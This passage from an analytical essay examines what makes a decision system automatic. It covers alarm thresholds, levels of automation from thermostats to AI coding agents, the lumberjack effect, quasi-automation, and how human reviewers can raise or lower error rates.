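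London Fire Brigade faced a similar calculation. According to BBC News' *London firefighters to halt automatic alarm callouts*, the Brigade said that genuine fires caused less than 1% of automatic alarms. At 1%, sending firefighters is worthwhile only if a missed fire does at least 99 times as much harm as a wasted journey. According to London Fire Brigade's *Automatic fire alarms*, the false calls use up around £7 million and 20,000 staff hours. The Brigade's guidance also notes that British standards may accept some false alarms for a given number of detectors but none that reach the fire service, so whether a detector's mistake is acceptable depends on whether it sends out a fire engine.

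The costs can also vary from case to case. In Elkan's example of card payments, refusing a fraudulent payment is worth $20 to the bank, refusing a legitimate one costs it $20 by annoying the customer, approving a fraudulent one loses the whole amount, and approving a legitimate one earns 2% of the amount. On these figures, the bank should refuse a $50 payment if the probability of fraud exceeds about 23%, but a $1,000 payment if it exceeds about 3.8%. As Elkan says, it can therefore be right to refuse a large payment that is very probably legitimate.

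Nesse (2018), in *The smoke detector principle*, uses the same reasoning to explain why the body so often produces pain, vomiting or anxiety without good cause, because these defences do little harm compared with failing to respond to a real danger. *The Limits of Earthquake Early Warning Accuracy and Best Alerting Strategy* applies it to earthquake alerts. People who can tolerate many false alerts should set a very low threshold, while others may do better with a higher one, so the same forecast can justify action for one user and not for another.

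### Open and closed loops

A heating timer that runs the furnace from six to eight every morning works in an open loop, because the heat doesn't affect when the furnace switches off. If someone leaves a window open, the timer still switches the furnace off at eight, while a thermostat, which works in a closed loop, keeps it on longer.

A system can act without closing a loop, as the timer does. A smoke detector connected to a sprinkler may put out the fire that triggered it, but in many installations the valve stays open until someone closes it, so the water keeps running after the smoke clears.

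*Humanwashing* (2026) distinguishes a control loop, in which a sensor, a controller and a motor or other actuator affect one another, from an information loop, in which people only learn what is happening, as when a friend keeps someone "in the loop". The paper also holds that decision systems have no analogue of the loops through which people supervise robots. That may be right about supervision, but decision systems can affect their own later readings. A bank that refuses a loan never finds out whether the applicant would have repaid it. If the bank then updates its rule from past repayments, it learns only from the people it accepted and can't tell from that data which refusals were mistaken.

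Even recommendations can have this effect when enough people follow them. *From decision aiding to the massive use of algorithms* (Bellenguez, Brauner and Tsoukiàs, 2024) discusses navigation apps that send drivers along side streets to avoid congestion. One driver who takes the advice has little effect, but thousands can fill the street, disturb its residents and eventually force the town to pay for improvements. The app then measures traffic that its own advice caused. Each driver is free to ignore the suggestion, so the app only informs the individual, but its designers still need to predict how the advice will affect the roads.

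### Actions that cannot be undone

Reversibility depends mostly on how much of the harm a later correction can remove, and how soon the correction has to come. A resident can silence a bell in seconds. A bank can approve a payment on the second attempt, but the customer may have missed a train by then. Nobody can recall water that a sprinkler has released or a missile that has hit its target.

The threshold rule already accounts for some of this, since an action that nobody can undo usually has a higher C_false. But the rule leaves out the option to wait. Suppose a minute's delay would show whether there was a fire, but would add 10 units of damage if there was. At a 1.9% probability of fire, waiting would add about 0.2 units of damage on average, far less than the expected loss from either opening the valve at once or ruling it out. Waiting would make no sense for a bell, which does little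 harm if it rings needlessly and is easy to stop.

Waiting can also be risky, because the damage from a spreading fire is irreversible. *Asymmetric limits on timely interventions from noisy epidemic data* treats the start of public health measures as a choice between acting now and waiting for more information. In this framework, a false alarm means acting too early and a miss means acting too late. The same framework applies to relaxing the measures when the epidemic declines.

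How far a decision can be reversed also limits what a later check can achieve. Baum and Laux distinguish review before an output takes effect from review afterwards. A reviewer can stop a bad decision if the company holds each day's decisions until someone has looked through them. But if the decisions took effect that morning, the company can use an evening audit only to improve the rule for next time or repair whatever damage is repairable.

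### Systems that prepare options

Many programs produce a plan for somebody to approve, rather than sounding an alarm or opening a valve. Cummings and Bruni divide such a decision process into three roles. The moderator keeps the process moving, the generator builds feasible solutions, and the decider selects one and can veto it. A person, a machine or both together can fill each role.

Bellenguez and colleagues illustrate the roles of moderator, generator and decider with a delivery company. The moderator notices that the current rounds don't work well and asks how one driver could serve every client in a day. The generator draws up possible rounds and compares them. The decider picks the one that the driver will follow. If software takes over only the generator's role, the moderator and decider are still human, and by the test the software informs the decider.

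Cummings and Bruni score each role from 2, entirely human, to −2, entirely automatic. They give the Patriot −2 as moderator, −2 as generator and 1 as decider. The last score is positive because the operator holds the veto. That score reflects the operator's greater authority, but the system still acts under the test because the missile launches if the operator does nothing.

*Human Trust-based Feedback Control* (2020) describes an older division into acquiring information, analysing it, deciding and carrying out the action. Cummings and Bruni's three roles cover only the analysis and the decision, and their model also treats carrying out the action as a separate, later step. A machine can automate just the choice or just its execution. A planner may choose a route that a person then drives, while an electric garage door carries out a choice a person made by pressing a button.

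A system that only prepares options can still affect the result considerably. Cummings and Bruni report an experiment in which 20 US Navy personnel matched missions to Tomahawk missiles using three interfaces. The first provided sorted tables and left most of the work to the user. The second added a computer search that the user could steer and whose results the user could edit. The third relied more heavily on the computer and gave the user fewer search criteria to choose from. The user made the final decision in every version, but performance was significantly worse with the third, while the other two did not differ significantly.

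In the delivery company, the generator's objective similarly shapes the options the dispatcher sees. Bellenguez and colleagues note that planning software usually minimises distance or time and rarely accounts for where the driver wants to stop for lunch. A person who plans by hand seldom finds the shortest round, which leaves some slack for the driver. The software can remove that slack before the dispatcher sees any options. It has only influenced the choice if the dispatcher can type in a different round, but if it accepts only its own proposals, it has acted on the alternatives by withholding them.

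### Agents whose actions nobody has listed

All the devices described so far have a short list of possible responses. A thermostat has two, and an engineer can work out the consequences of each in advance. A software agent with tools is a program, often built around a language model, that can run commands, open web pages or send messages to reach a goal. It chooses a tool, writes the input, reads the result and chooses again. With 10 tools and 5 steps, there are 100,000 possible sequences of tools, even without counting the different messages the agent might write.

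An agent's designers can list its tools but not everything it might do with them. This makes the threshold rule hard to apply, because the rule requires knowing how bad each mistaken action would be. Some tools can also be used both to inform and to act. With a web browser, an agent can look up the price of a flight or buy the ticket. An agent that handles a whole task may fill all three of Cummings and Bruni's roles, with a person supplying only the goal.

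Designers can respond by limiting the types of action a system can take. They might let an agent read files freely, require approval before it spends money, and give it no means of deleting anything. Baum and Laux call this kind of control anticipatory if people set the limits for a particular use and can revise them with experience. They suggest that it may remain workable where agents act too fast or on too large a scale for anyone to correct them as they go. But the limits have to cover combinations of actions as well as single steps. An agent that can both read a confidential file and send email could send the file to a stranger, even though each permission may be harmless on its own.

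## The absence of human participation and its degrees

People decide in advance what an AI agent may do, but they may see little of what it then does within those limits. Similarly, a thermostat's owner chooses the temperature but may be asleep or at work when the furnace starts. The third condition is that no person takes part in the individual case, so applying it requires separating what people contribute beforehand from what they contribute in the case itself.

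### Where people enter

People can participate in an automatic system by designing it, choosing its settings, switching it on, taking part in individual cases, or reviewing its record later. With a bank's loan program, for instance, engineers write the scoring rule, a manager sets the score below which the program refuses applications, and a technician starts the program. A loan officer may look at a particular application before the bank sends its answer, and an auditor may read a sample of refusals at the end of the year.

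The absence of human participation has to be judged in the individual case, because otherwise no system would qualify as automatic. Every device has a designer, and somebody has set or started nearly all of them. If design counted as participation, a thermostat would be no more automatic than a stove that someone feeds by hand. One can still argue that the designer really decides, but the thermostat starts the furnace unattended either way. A later audit of a bank's loan refusals doesn't count as participation either, since by then the refused applicants may have gone without the money for months. An officer who reads the file before the refusal goes out does participate, even if the bank calls the job quality control.

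FAA's *Automation* (2003), a chapter of the US aviation regulator's design standard, defines automation as a device's independent accomplishment of a function that a human formerly carried out. The word "independent" comes close to the third condition of the working definition, which depends only on whether anyone takes part now. But the FAA's definition also requires that a human once carried out the function. Read literally, it excludes a car's airbag, because no person ever fired one in the few hundredths of a second that a crash allows.

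### A thermostat whose owner changes the setting every day

Suppose the owner of a thermostat turns the dial from 17 to 20 °C every morning at seven. The room is at 17 °C, so the furnace starts at once. It then starts another 20 times during the day as the house loses heat. The owner is out by then and doesn't know whether the furnace is running, so she takes no part in those 20 starts. But at seven she uses the thermostat much as she would use a switch, because the furnace comes on when she turns the dial.

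By this count, 20 of the 21 starts were automatic. The share would be lower if she turned the dial whenever she felt chilly. If the furnace started only when she turned the dial, the thermostat would be just a manual switch.

A useful test is whether the person's contribution could have depended on the details of the case. Someone who sets a thermostat at seven can't take account of a window that blows open at two. In the same way, a bank manager who sets the minimum score on Monday takes no part in Tuesday's refusals. But if she sees a particular application on Tuesday and lowers the minimum to let it through, she has taken part in that case, even though she only changed a setting.

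Whether a person takes part also depends on what counts as a case. The owner takes no part in the thermostat's 20 daily decisions about when to run the furnace, but she does decide each morning how warm the house should be. A coding agent, an AI program that edits and runs software, raises the same difficulty on a larger scale. A programmer might ask it to fix a fault, let it run 60 commands unwatched, and read the finished change before adding it to the product. The programmer took part in the decision to accept the change, but not in the 60 commands, any of which could have deleted a file.

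Some people are involved only because they are part of the situation that the system senses. A driver who stops on a detector loop hasn't helped to run the traffic signal. A pedestrian who presses the button at a crossing comes closer to participating, but the press only registers that somebody wants to cross, and the controller still determines when the light changes. The button of an electric garage door is different because pressing it determines that the door will move.

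Systems in which employees supply the program's inputs are harder to classify. A clerk who copies an applicant's income from a payslip adds no judgement, and a scanner could do the same work. But a clerk who rates the applicant's reliability from 1 to 5 makes a judgement, which may strongly affect the program's result. It seems best to count people as taking part when they contribute a judgement about the case. By that test, the system is still automatic with the first clerk but not with the second, even if the second never sees the outcome.

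### Ten levels of automation

Most systems outside the home involve both people and machines, so researchers have tried to grade the mixture. The best-known scale comes from *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978), a review of how people remotely control undersea vehicles equipped with mechanical arms and sensors. The table lists the scale's ten levels, paraphrased from the later wording that most authors reproduce, and shows how far each meets the third condition.

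| Level | What the computer does | Does a person take part in the individual case? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Offers no help | Yes |
| 2 | Lists all the options | Yes |
| 3 | Narrows them to a few | Yes |
| 4 | Suggests one | Yes |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the person approves | Yes |
| 6 | Carries it out unless the person vetoes it in a limited time | Yes, if someone considers the veto |
| 7 | Carries it out, then informs the person | No |
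| 8 | Carries it out and informs the person only on request | No |
| 9 | Carries it out and informs the person only if its own rules call for that | No |
| 10 | Decides and acts without regard to the person | No |

A level 6 system can meet the second condition, action, without meeting the third, the absence of human participation. The Patriot missile system meets the test for action, but an operator who studies the target before the time for a veto runs out is participating in that instance. Whether this affects the outcome is a separate question. If the same countdown ran in an empty control room, the firing would be fully automatic, although the manual would still describe a level 6 system.

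The third condition does not distinguish between levels 7 to 10. These levels differ mainly in what people learn afterwards, which matters for reviewing the system but not for who chose the response. The steps between levels are also uneven. Moving from level 3 to level 4 only changes what appears on a screen. Moving from level 5 to level 6 means the system no longer needs a person's approval and acts unless a person stops it, which Baum and Laux consider a difference in kind.

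### Grading four functions separately

The ten levels mostly concern who chooses and carries out a response, and cover little of who gathers and interprets the information. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) therefore grades four functions separately, each from low to high automation: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision and carrying out the action. *What to Automate* (Taylor, 2013) distinguishes the two parts of such a grade. The type of automation is the part of human information processing that the machine supports, and the level is how control is divided between person and machine.

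Slides hosted by NASA from a 2021 lecture by Christopher Wickens illustrate levels of automation with equipment that helps pilots avoid collisions. At a low level of analysis, the display shows all nearby aircraft, while at a high level it shows only the one most likely to be a threat. A low level of decision support offers possible manoeuvres, such as climbing or turning left, while a high level gives a single command to climb and sometimes carries it out.

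If each system has four grades, one system is clearly more automated than another when none of its grades is lower and at least one is higher. Many pairs can't be ranked this way. For example, one display might show only the most threatening aircraft and suggest no manoeuvres, while another shows every aircraft and suggests several manoeuvres. The first has a higher grade for analysis but a lower one for decision selection. Ranking them would require deciding how much extra analysis is worth a given amount of decision support, and there is no accepted unit for that.

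The devices discussed so far fit on Parasuraman and colleagues' scale, as do a loan program and a coding agent. The grades below are rough and assume that the consequence in question is the one people installed the system to produce.

| System | Acquiring information | Analysing it | Selecting the response | Carrying it out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Room thermostat | High | High | High | High |
| Smoke detector with a bell | High | High | Low: people choose what to do | Low: people leave or investigate |
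| Smoke detector with an automatic call | High | High | High if the fire service attends every such call; low if an operator judges each one | Low: firefighters drive there |
| Smoke detector with a sprinkler valve | High | High | High | High |
| Vehicle-actuated signal | High | High | High | High for the lamps; low for stopping cars |
| Loan program that refuses by itself | Medium: the applicant fills in a form | High | High | High |
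| Loan program whose output an officer must approve | Medium | High | Medium | High |
| Coding agent that asks before each command | High | High | Medium: the programmer approves | High |
| Coding agent with standing permission | High | High | High | High |

If the fire service attends every automatic call, people do all the physical work but add no judgement about the case, just as the copying clerk adds none to the figure on the payslip. The grade for selecting the response therefore matters more for the third condition than the grade for carrying it out.

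The two coding agents may run the same program. Many such agents let the user approve all future commands of a certain kind, such as running tests. A programmer who does this approves a setting instead of each command, and later tests run without her participation.

### Which parts a designer can hand over

A designer can use a scale to describe how much of the work a machine does, but still has to choose the right amount. Engineers have proposed several formulas for this choice. One is to compare people and machines task by task, using lists of what each does better. Another is to automate whatever can be automated and leave the rest to people. A third is to give each task to whichever does it at the best overall value. Kaliardos (1999) reports in the MIT doctoral thesis *Semi-Structured Decision Processes* that these formulas have had little success in practice. The best division for each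 task may not be best for the whole system, and people who get only the leftover tasks, such as watching dials, tend to become bored and lose track of what is happening.

Kaliardos asks which parts of a decision process people understand well enough to write down, rather than offering a formula of his own. He calls a process structured if people can reduce it to well-defined rules, and unstructured otherwise. His test is whether a traditional computer program could express the process with mathematical functions or "if this, then that" statements. A rule can include chance and still pass. For example, the procedure for choosing by coin toss is clear, even though nobody can predict the result.

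Most decision processes contain both structured and unstructured parts, and Kaliardos calls these processes semi-structured. His diagrams show how information passes from one part to the next. In a heated building, the owner decides how warm the rooms should be, which is the unstructured part, and a structured controller then keeps them at that temperature. The controller's part is easy to automate because its goal, inputs and output are well defined.

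The owner's part is harder to write down. She weighs comfort against the cost of fuel, though she might struggle to say how much she would pay for one extra degree. She can also use information that nobody planned for, while the controller uses only the readings its designer provided. If the thermostat drifts out of calibration, she feels cold and turns the dial up without working out what has gone wrong. If a fan belt breaks, she may notice the noise.

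The owner in the earlier example could also hand over some of this to a programmable thermostat. If she set it to 20 °C from seven o'clock, it would make the change she used to make every morning by turning the dial. But the schedule only suits days like the one she had in mind, and the thermostat will warm an empty house if she goes away and forgets to cancel the schedule. Kaliardos points out that the extra automation also needs a more complicated panel, with automatic and manual modes that the owner can confuse.

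A car engine can be designed to handle some problems without the driver, but not all of them. When the coolant gets too hot, a fan draws air through the radiator, and the driver doesn't need to think about it. This works because engineers know the coolant's properties and the range of conditions in which the car will operate. Yet most cars also have a temperature gauge or a warning light. Engineers could make an overheated engine switch off automatically, but doing so in the middle of traffic might be more dangerous than the overheating, so they leave that choice to the driver, who can see the road.

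For alarms, the order is reversed. The structured part comes first and informs people, whose response is the unstructured part. A detector connected to a bell has this form, while one connected to a sprinkler has only the structured part. The framework gives a reason for choosing between them, since an engineer can more confidently leave the response to a machine if she can state in advance the right response to every reading.

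However, whether a process is structured doesn't determine whether it is automatic. A clerk who follows a checklist carries out a structured process by hand. Kaliardos counts neural networks as unstructured, even though they run on machines, because training sets their behaviour and the designer doesn't fully specify it. The smoke detector that Xu and colleagues trained is therefore automatic but unstructured.

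This possibility has become much more important since 1999. Kaliardos considered neural networks useful in limited situations, and found it hard to imagine a computer writing a compelling story without human help. Language models now write stories and software, so a designer can hand over much work that nobody has managed to write down as rules. Under the framework, a designer who does this still gives up the ability to specify beforehand how the machine will respond. The framework is also partly subjective, as Kaliardos accepts, because a process counts as unstructured only until somebody understands it well enough.

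### Cars and AI agents

The engineers' association SAE International publishes a separate scale for driving, standard J3016. It grades features that steer a car or control its speed for a sustained period.

| Level | What the feature does | What the person has to do |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | At most warns or intervenes for a moment | Drive |
| 1 | Either steers or controls speed | Do the rest and watch the road |
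| 2 | Steers and controls speed | Watch the road and take over at any time |
| 3 | Does all the driving in certain conditions | Take over when the feature asks |
| 4 | Does all the driving in certain conditions and can stop safely by itself | Nothing in those conditions |
| 5 | Does all the driving wherever a person could | Nothing |

The levels don't correspond neatly to the working definition, because they measure how much of a continuing task the machine performs rather than whether anyone takes part in a particular response. Automatic emergency braking is at level 0 because it acts only for a moment, yet it may well qualify as an automatic decision-making system, since it distinguishes an obstacle from a clear road and brakes when the driver hasn't. A level 2 feature does much more of the driving, but somebody is supposed to watch it throughout.

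Researchers have proposed similar levels for AI agents. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) names five levels after the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. An operator directs the work and calls on the agent for help, while an observer can only watch the agent or stop it. *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not Be Developed* (Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) bases its levels on how much control the AI model has over the program. At the lowest level, the model's output has no effect on what the program does next, and at the highest the model can write and run new code on its own.

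These two scales can give different results for the same agent. An agent that writes and runs its own code but waits for approval before each run is near the top of the scale for programs, though its user is still an approver. For the third condition, the user's role is the better guide, because an agent's ability to write code doesn't determine whether anyone checks the code.

*GenAI as complete cognitive automation for untrained users at population scale* (2026) applies the older four-part scale to generative AI and argues that generative AI automates all four functions at once. However, the paper's fourth function covers only specifying an action, not carrying it out. A chatbot that finds the facts, weighs them, picks an answer and drafts an email has performed all four functions in this sense, but the user still has to send the email. An agent with access to the mailbox could send it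 by itself.

### What more automation does to performance

Giving a machine more of the work should improve performance while the machine works properly, but people may then be less able to take over when it fails. Researchers call this the lumberjack effect, because taller trees fall harder. Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues defend it in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, relying on a 2014 meta-analysis (a study that pools earlier results) that three of them published with another colleague.

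The meta-analysis covered 18 experiments, each comparing at least two degrees of automation. Participants worked on simulated tasks such as process control, air traffic control and managing drones. Because the experiments measured performance in different ways, the researchers converted the results to ranks. In each experiment, they ranked the versions by degree of automation and by how well people performed, and treated two versions as tied if the difference between them was not statistically significant.

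They then calculated Kendall's tau, which compares the two rankings pair by pair. It is 1 if more automation always goes with a higher score, −1 if it always goes with a lower one, and 0 if there is no consistent direction. Suppose an experiment has three degrees of automation, and only the highest produces significantly better performance than the others. Two of the three pairs agree with the ranking by automation and the third is a tie, so tau is 2/√(3 × 2), or about 0.82, with the usual correction for ties.

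| Measure | Experiments | Average tau as automation increases | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation worked | 16 | +0.51 | below 0.001 |
| Performance after it broke down | 9 | −0.34 | 0.03 |
| Performance on a second task while it worked | 8 | +0.29 | 0.04 |
| Workload as participants rated it | 12 | −0.24 | about 0.05 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 | about 0.05 |

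Situation awareness is how well operators understand the current state of the system and what it is likely to do next. The evidence that automation helps is strongest for routine work, where the average comes from 16 experiments and a clear majority found a benefit. The evidence for harm when automation breaks down is weaker, and the evidence on workload and awareness is weaker still, with individual experiments disagreeing. In Endsley and Kaber (1999), *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload*, for example, participants rated their workload higher with automation, and their awareness also improved.

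Six experiments compared a version that only supplied or analysed information with a more automated one that helped to choose or carry out a response. Tau was +0.68 for routine performance and −0.90 after a breakdown. If that holds generally, operators lose most when they stop choosing what to do. But the second figure seems to come from only two experiments, because the others did not measure performance after a breakdown. The comparison also doesn't quite match the distinction between informing and acting, since a program that only recommends a response counts as the more automated version.

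Tau shows the direction of an effect but not its size. A gain of half a second and a gain of ten minutes can both produce a tau of 1. This matters because the right amount of automation depends on the sizes. Let q be the probability that the automation fails on a given occasion, B the benefit of the higher degree when it works, and L the extra loss when it fails. By the same reasoning as in the threshold rule for action, the higher degree is worthwhile on average if

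q < B / (B + L).

If the extra automation saves 1 unit on a normal occasion (B) and causes 50 units of extra loss when it fails (L), it is worthwhile only if it fails on fewer than about 1 occasion in 51. The meta-analysis suggests that B and L are often both positive, but it does not estimate either.

The participants were also students in all but four of the experiments. Jamieson and Skraaning (2019), in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, therefore tested the effect with licensed crews in a full-scale simulator of a nuclear power plant. The crews used a computerised system for following written procedures, which could run manually or at three degrees of automation. Situation awareness rose with the degree of automation, although it had been predicted to fall. The study found no effect on workload or on performance after a failure.

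Wickens and colleagues replied that the experiment had not really tested the prediction, because the failure was in a plant valve that did not close, while the computerised system kept working. One would expect a working system to help operators deal with a faulty valve, and more automation might well help them more. Wickens and colleagues also objected that the experimenters measured awareness by asking operators which readings were important, when they should have asked what those readings were at the time. With eight crews in each condition, the experiment might have been too small to detect an effect, and it did not measure routine performance. The crews' own ratings did suggest that they felt further removed from the process as automation increased.

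The objection about the valve is the most damaging, since the lumberjack effect is a prediction about what happens when automation fails. The experiment still gives some reason to doubt that automation generally makes trained crews less aware. Wickens and colleagues accept that the 2014 meta-analysis included few studies of professionals in realistic settings, and they consider it an open question whether the effect extends to them.

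Research on driving is also inconclusive. Vasta and Biondi (2025), in *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement*, report that some earlier studies found a marked increase in glances away from the road when the automation was on, but that studies disagreed about whether workload differed from that in manual driving.

*GenAI as complete cognitive automation for untrained users at population scale* argues that the older results may not apply to generative AI, because they come from trained operators in narrow tasks, while nearly a billion people now use the technology. "Trained" seems too strong a word for students who had practised a simulation, but the point about narrow tasks is sound. An operator of a simulated plant knows when the automation has broken down, whereas someone who asks a chatbot about an unfamiliar subject may get a wrong answer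 with no sign of failure.

### Does a ladder of levels mislead?

Control often shifts from moment to moment, so a system may not stay on one rung of a ladder. Kaliardos notes that an airliner's pilot can choose between several modes of control in a single flight. The pilot might set the aircraft's attitude, meaning its tilt, give it a heading to hold, or enter a whole route and let the computer choose the headings. Rieth, Onnasch and Hagemann (2024) distinguish adaptable automation, where the operator decides when and how much to delegate, from adaptive automation, where the system does. A single level could only describe either kind by an average that may never occur in practice. Taylor traces many of automation's unexpected drawbacks to designers who fix its type and level in advance.

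Defenders of levels can reply that levels belong to functions, and that a whole machine need not have one. J3016 already assigns a level to the feature in use, so a car might be at level 2 on the motorway and level 0 ten minutes later in town. Similarly, one can grade a pilot's selection of headings separately from the autopilot's control of the wings, and change the grades when the pilot changes modes. This answers the objection about shifting control, but it loses the single number that made the scale attractive.

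It doesn't address the further complaint that levels are a poor guide to design. Jamieson and Skraaning doubt that anyone can use them to predict performance in a complex system, because results from simple systems don't reveal how complex ones behave. They would rather derive principles from studying complex systems. Wickens (2017), in *Automation Stages & Levels, 20 Years After*, argues that researchers can resolve some of the doubts about the model's usefulness in design by simplifying it in places and elaborating it in others. The nuclear experiment was too indirect a test to settle this dispute.

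Classifying a system requires fewer distinctions between levels than designing one does. The third condition depends only on whether a person contributed a judgement in a given case, and the answer can change during the day. When a police officer takes over a junction for ten minutes, the signal is not automatic during that time, but it becomes automatic again when the officer leaves.

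## Supervision: when a person's presence changes the outcome

A police officer who directs traffic at a junction changes what happens there. An officer who only watches the traffic lights may change nothing, or may prevent a crash if they fail. Whether supervision affects the outcome depends on when the supervisor can step in, and on what she knows and can do at that point.

### Approving, watching and auditing

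A bank that refuses loans automatically could make a loan officer an approver, a watcher or an auditor of the refusals. An approver reads each refusal, and the bank sends it only if she agrees. A watcher sees the refusals as they go out and can stop one. An auditor reads a sample at the end of the month. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives the usual names for these positions: in the loop, on the loop and over the loop.

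The approver is a gate in Baum and Laux's sense, since no refusal goes out without her, and the watcher is a switch. The auditor is neither, because her review comes too late for this month's applicants, but she can find faults that an approver would probably miss. If the program refuses applicants from one town twice as often as similar applicants elsewhere, each refusal may look reasonable by itself, and the pattern appears only when someone compares many refusals.

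*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* points out that people designed these supervision arrangements for programs that give a person one result at a time. A programmer who has to approve every command a coding agent runs may soon start approving them without reading them.

### Pressing a button when a light comes on

In Thompson's view, a person who only pushes a button in response to a light does no useful supervising. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge had made a similar point two years earlier in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a paper on industrial control rooms. She wrote that an operator who merely carries out a computer's instructions acts as a transducer, a part that turns one signal into another, and that the computer could just as well operate a more reliable part.

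The person is useful only if something could lead her not to press the button, such as information that the machine lacks. Thompson thought people insist on supervising complex systems because they can always ask "But what if...?" about some feature that the designer left out. The radar at Thule worked as specified in 1960, but the specification had not allowed for the moon. People could consider the moon as an explanation, even though it normally has nothing to do with missiles.

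A supervisor who sees only the machine's output has much less information. At Three Mile Island, the American nuclear plant where a reactor partly melted in 1979, a lamp on the control panel showed only whether the system had signalled a valve to close. The valve had stuck open, and for over two hours the operators believed it was shut. Thompson took the accident as a sign that engineers were far from knowing how to combine human intelligence with a computer's specialised skill under pressure.

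Information is of little use without the time to consider it and the competence to understand it. The loan officer may have the whole file, but if she has never assessed a self-employed applicant, she can't tell whether the program has misread the accounts. She also needs the authority to change the result. If she has to write a report to her manager every time she overrules the program, using that authority makes extra work for her. Finally, she has to be willing to disagree, which is hard if she believes that the program is usually right and that she will be blamed if she overrules it wrongly.

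### Quasi-automation

In *Liable, but Not in Control?*, Wagner (2019) uses the term quasi-automation for systems that are fully automatic except for a person who rubber-stamps their decisions. He discusses self-driving cars, border searches and the moderation of Facebook posts.

In a partly self-driving car, the driver is supposed to take over when something goes wrong. Studies that Wagner cites found that people need about 10 seconds to regain basic control and 30 to 40 seconds to regain adequate control. At 100 km/h, a car covers about 280 metres in 10 seconds and roughly a kilometre in 35. The driver therefore can't prevent a sudden crash. Wagner suggests the driver is there to reassure the public and to be liable for accidents.

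At some borders, a program uses airline booking records and social media data to estimate which passengers might be criminals, and police officers decide whom to search. Officers can ignore the program in theory, but Wagner thinks they rarely do, partly because the police use the searches to test and adjust it. This is the weakest of his cases, because it rests partly on conversations with people familiar with the practice. He also cites a figure that EU border guards take an average of 12 seconds to decide whether a traveller is legitimate, but this describes ordinary checks and doesn't show how long officers spend on the program's suggestions.

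Wagner wrote in 2019 that software at Facebook chose which posts reported by users would reach a human moderator. The moderators, who had no influence over this selection, were badly paid and typically had a few seconds to decide on each post. Another program checked their decisions for consistency.

Wagner proposes seven criteria for recognising quasi-automation:

| Criterion | Sign of quasi-automation |
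|---|---|
| Time | The person has little time for the task |
| Qualification | The person has little training for it |
| Liability | The person bears much of the legal liability if the system fails |
| Support | The person gets little psychological or other help with demanding work |
| Adaptation | The person has to adapt to the system instead of the reverse |
| Information | The person can't see everything relevant |
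| Agency | The person lacks the authority to change results, or hardly ever does so |

A company that gives a reviewer a lot of liability but little control may have put her there to take the blame. The liability criterion differs from the others because liability itself doesn't make anyone a worse reviewer.

A clerk who signs every refusal unread contributes no judgement, so the system still meets the third condition. Nothing goes out if she stays at home, but nobody considers the application when she comes to work either. (Laws have their own tests of whether a person's involvement is real.)

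### When review makes results worse

Even a reviewer who reads every case can do more harm than good. Let e be the share of cases in which the machine errs, c the share of those errors that the reviewer catches and corrects, and f the share of correct results that she wrongly overturns. After review, the error rate is

e(1 − c) + (1 − e)f.

The first term is the rate of errors she misses, and the second is the rate of errors she adds. If the machine errs in 5% of cases and she catches 20% of the errors but overturns 2% of correct results, the final error rate is 0.05 × 0.80 + 0.95 × 0.02, or 5.9%. In 1,000 cases she removes 10 errors and adds 19. She adds more than she removes because correct results are 19 times as common as errors.

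| Machine's error rate | Errors caught | Correct results overturned | Final error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 20% | 2% | 17.6% |
| 5% | 20% | 2% | 5.9% |
| 5% | 60% | 1% | about 3.0% |
| 1% | 60% | 1% | about 1.4% |

Review reduces the error rate only if the program's own error rate, e, is greater than f/(c + f). This threshold is about 9.1% for the weaker reviewer and about 1.6% for the better one. If a company cuts its program's error rate from 5% to 1% and keeps the better reviewer, it will therefore end up with more errors than the improved program would make alone.

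The formula gives all errors equal weight. If each of the machine's errors did 5 units of harm and each wrongly overturned result did 1, the machine alone would do 250 units of harm in 1,000 cases. The weaker reviewer would reduce this to 219, even though she increased the total number of errors. For example, a hospital might reasonably accept many needless second scans to find one more tumour.

The arithmetic also raises a doubt about Wagner's suggestion that a reviewer should disagree with the machine regularly. If the machine's error rate is 5%, the reviewer who raises it changes 2.9% of results, and the one who nearly halves it changes about 4%. An employer could hardly tell them apart by how often they disagree with the machine. It would learn more by checking the results they changed, because the first reviewer is right in about a third of those cases and the second in about three quarters.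 It could also include cases with known errors and count how many each reviewer catches.

A heavy workload can turn a good reviewer into a poor one. Someone who reviews 400 cases in an eight-hour day has 72 seconds for each, without breaks. That may be enough to see that a date is missing, but probably not to read a medical history or telephone an applicant's employer. She could do better by reviewing fewer cases if she knew which were most likely to be wrong. Suppose the machine gets 5% of the 400 cases wrong, and 100 of the cases contain 80% of the errors. If she reviewed only those 100, she would have nearly five minutes for each. If she then caught 60% of the errors among them and overturned 1% of the correct results, the final error rate across all 400 cases would be about 2.8%.

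### Experiments on people who check machines

Automation bias is the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output and to discount information that contradicts it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that it can lead people to follow wrong advice and to overlook problems that the machine failed to flag. The strength of the bias appears to vary with the task, the interface and whether people have to account for their decisions.

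Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, measured c and f almost directly. They asked 2,784 online workers to check ten figures for greenhouse gas emissions, each against a table from a company report, and mark each figure correct or incorrect. The figures supposedly came from an AI, but the researchers had chosen them so they could control the errors. They scored the last seven tables, four of which came with a wrong figure.

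The workers judged about two thirds of the figures correctly. If they had accepted every figure, they would have been right about three out of seven, or 43%, so checking helped. But the machine in this experiment was wrong more often than right. If people checking a machine with a 5% error rate wrongly rejected one correct figure in ten, they would add more errors than the machine had made.

Workers caught 82% of the figures with a mistyped digit and about 77% of those taken from the wrong year or category, but only 31% of those that broke a rule about which emissions to count. In one table the figure was right, but seeing why required knowledge of two accounting methods, and only 21% of workers accepted it. Workers spent about 55 seconds on a figure whether it was right or wrong.

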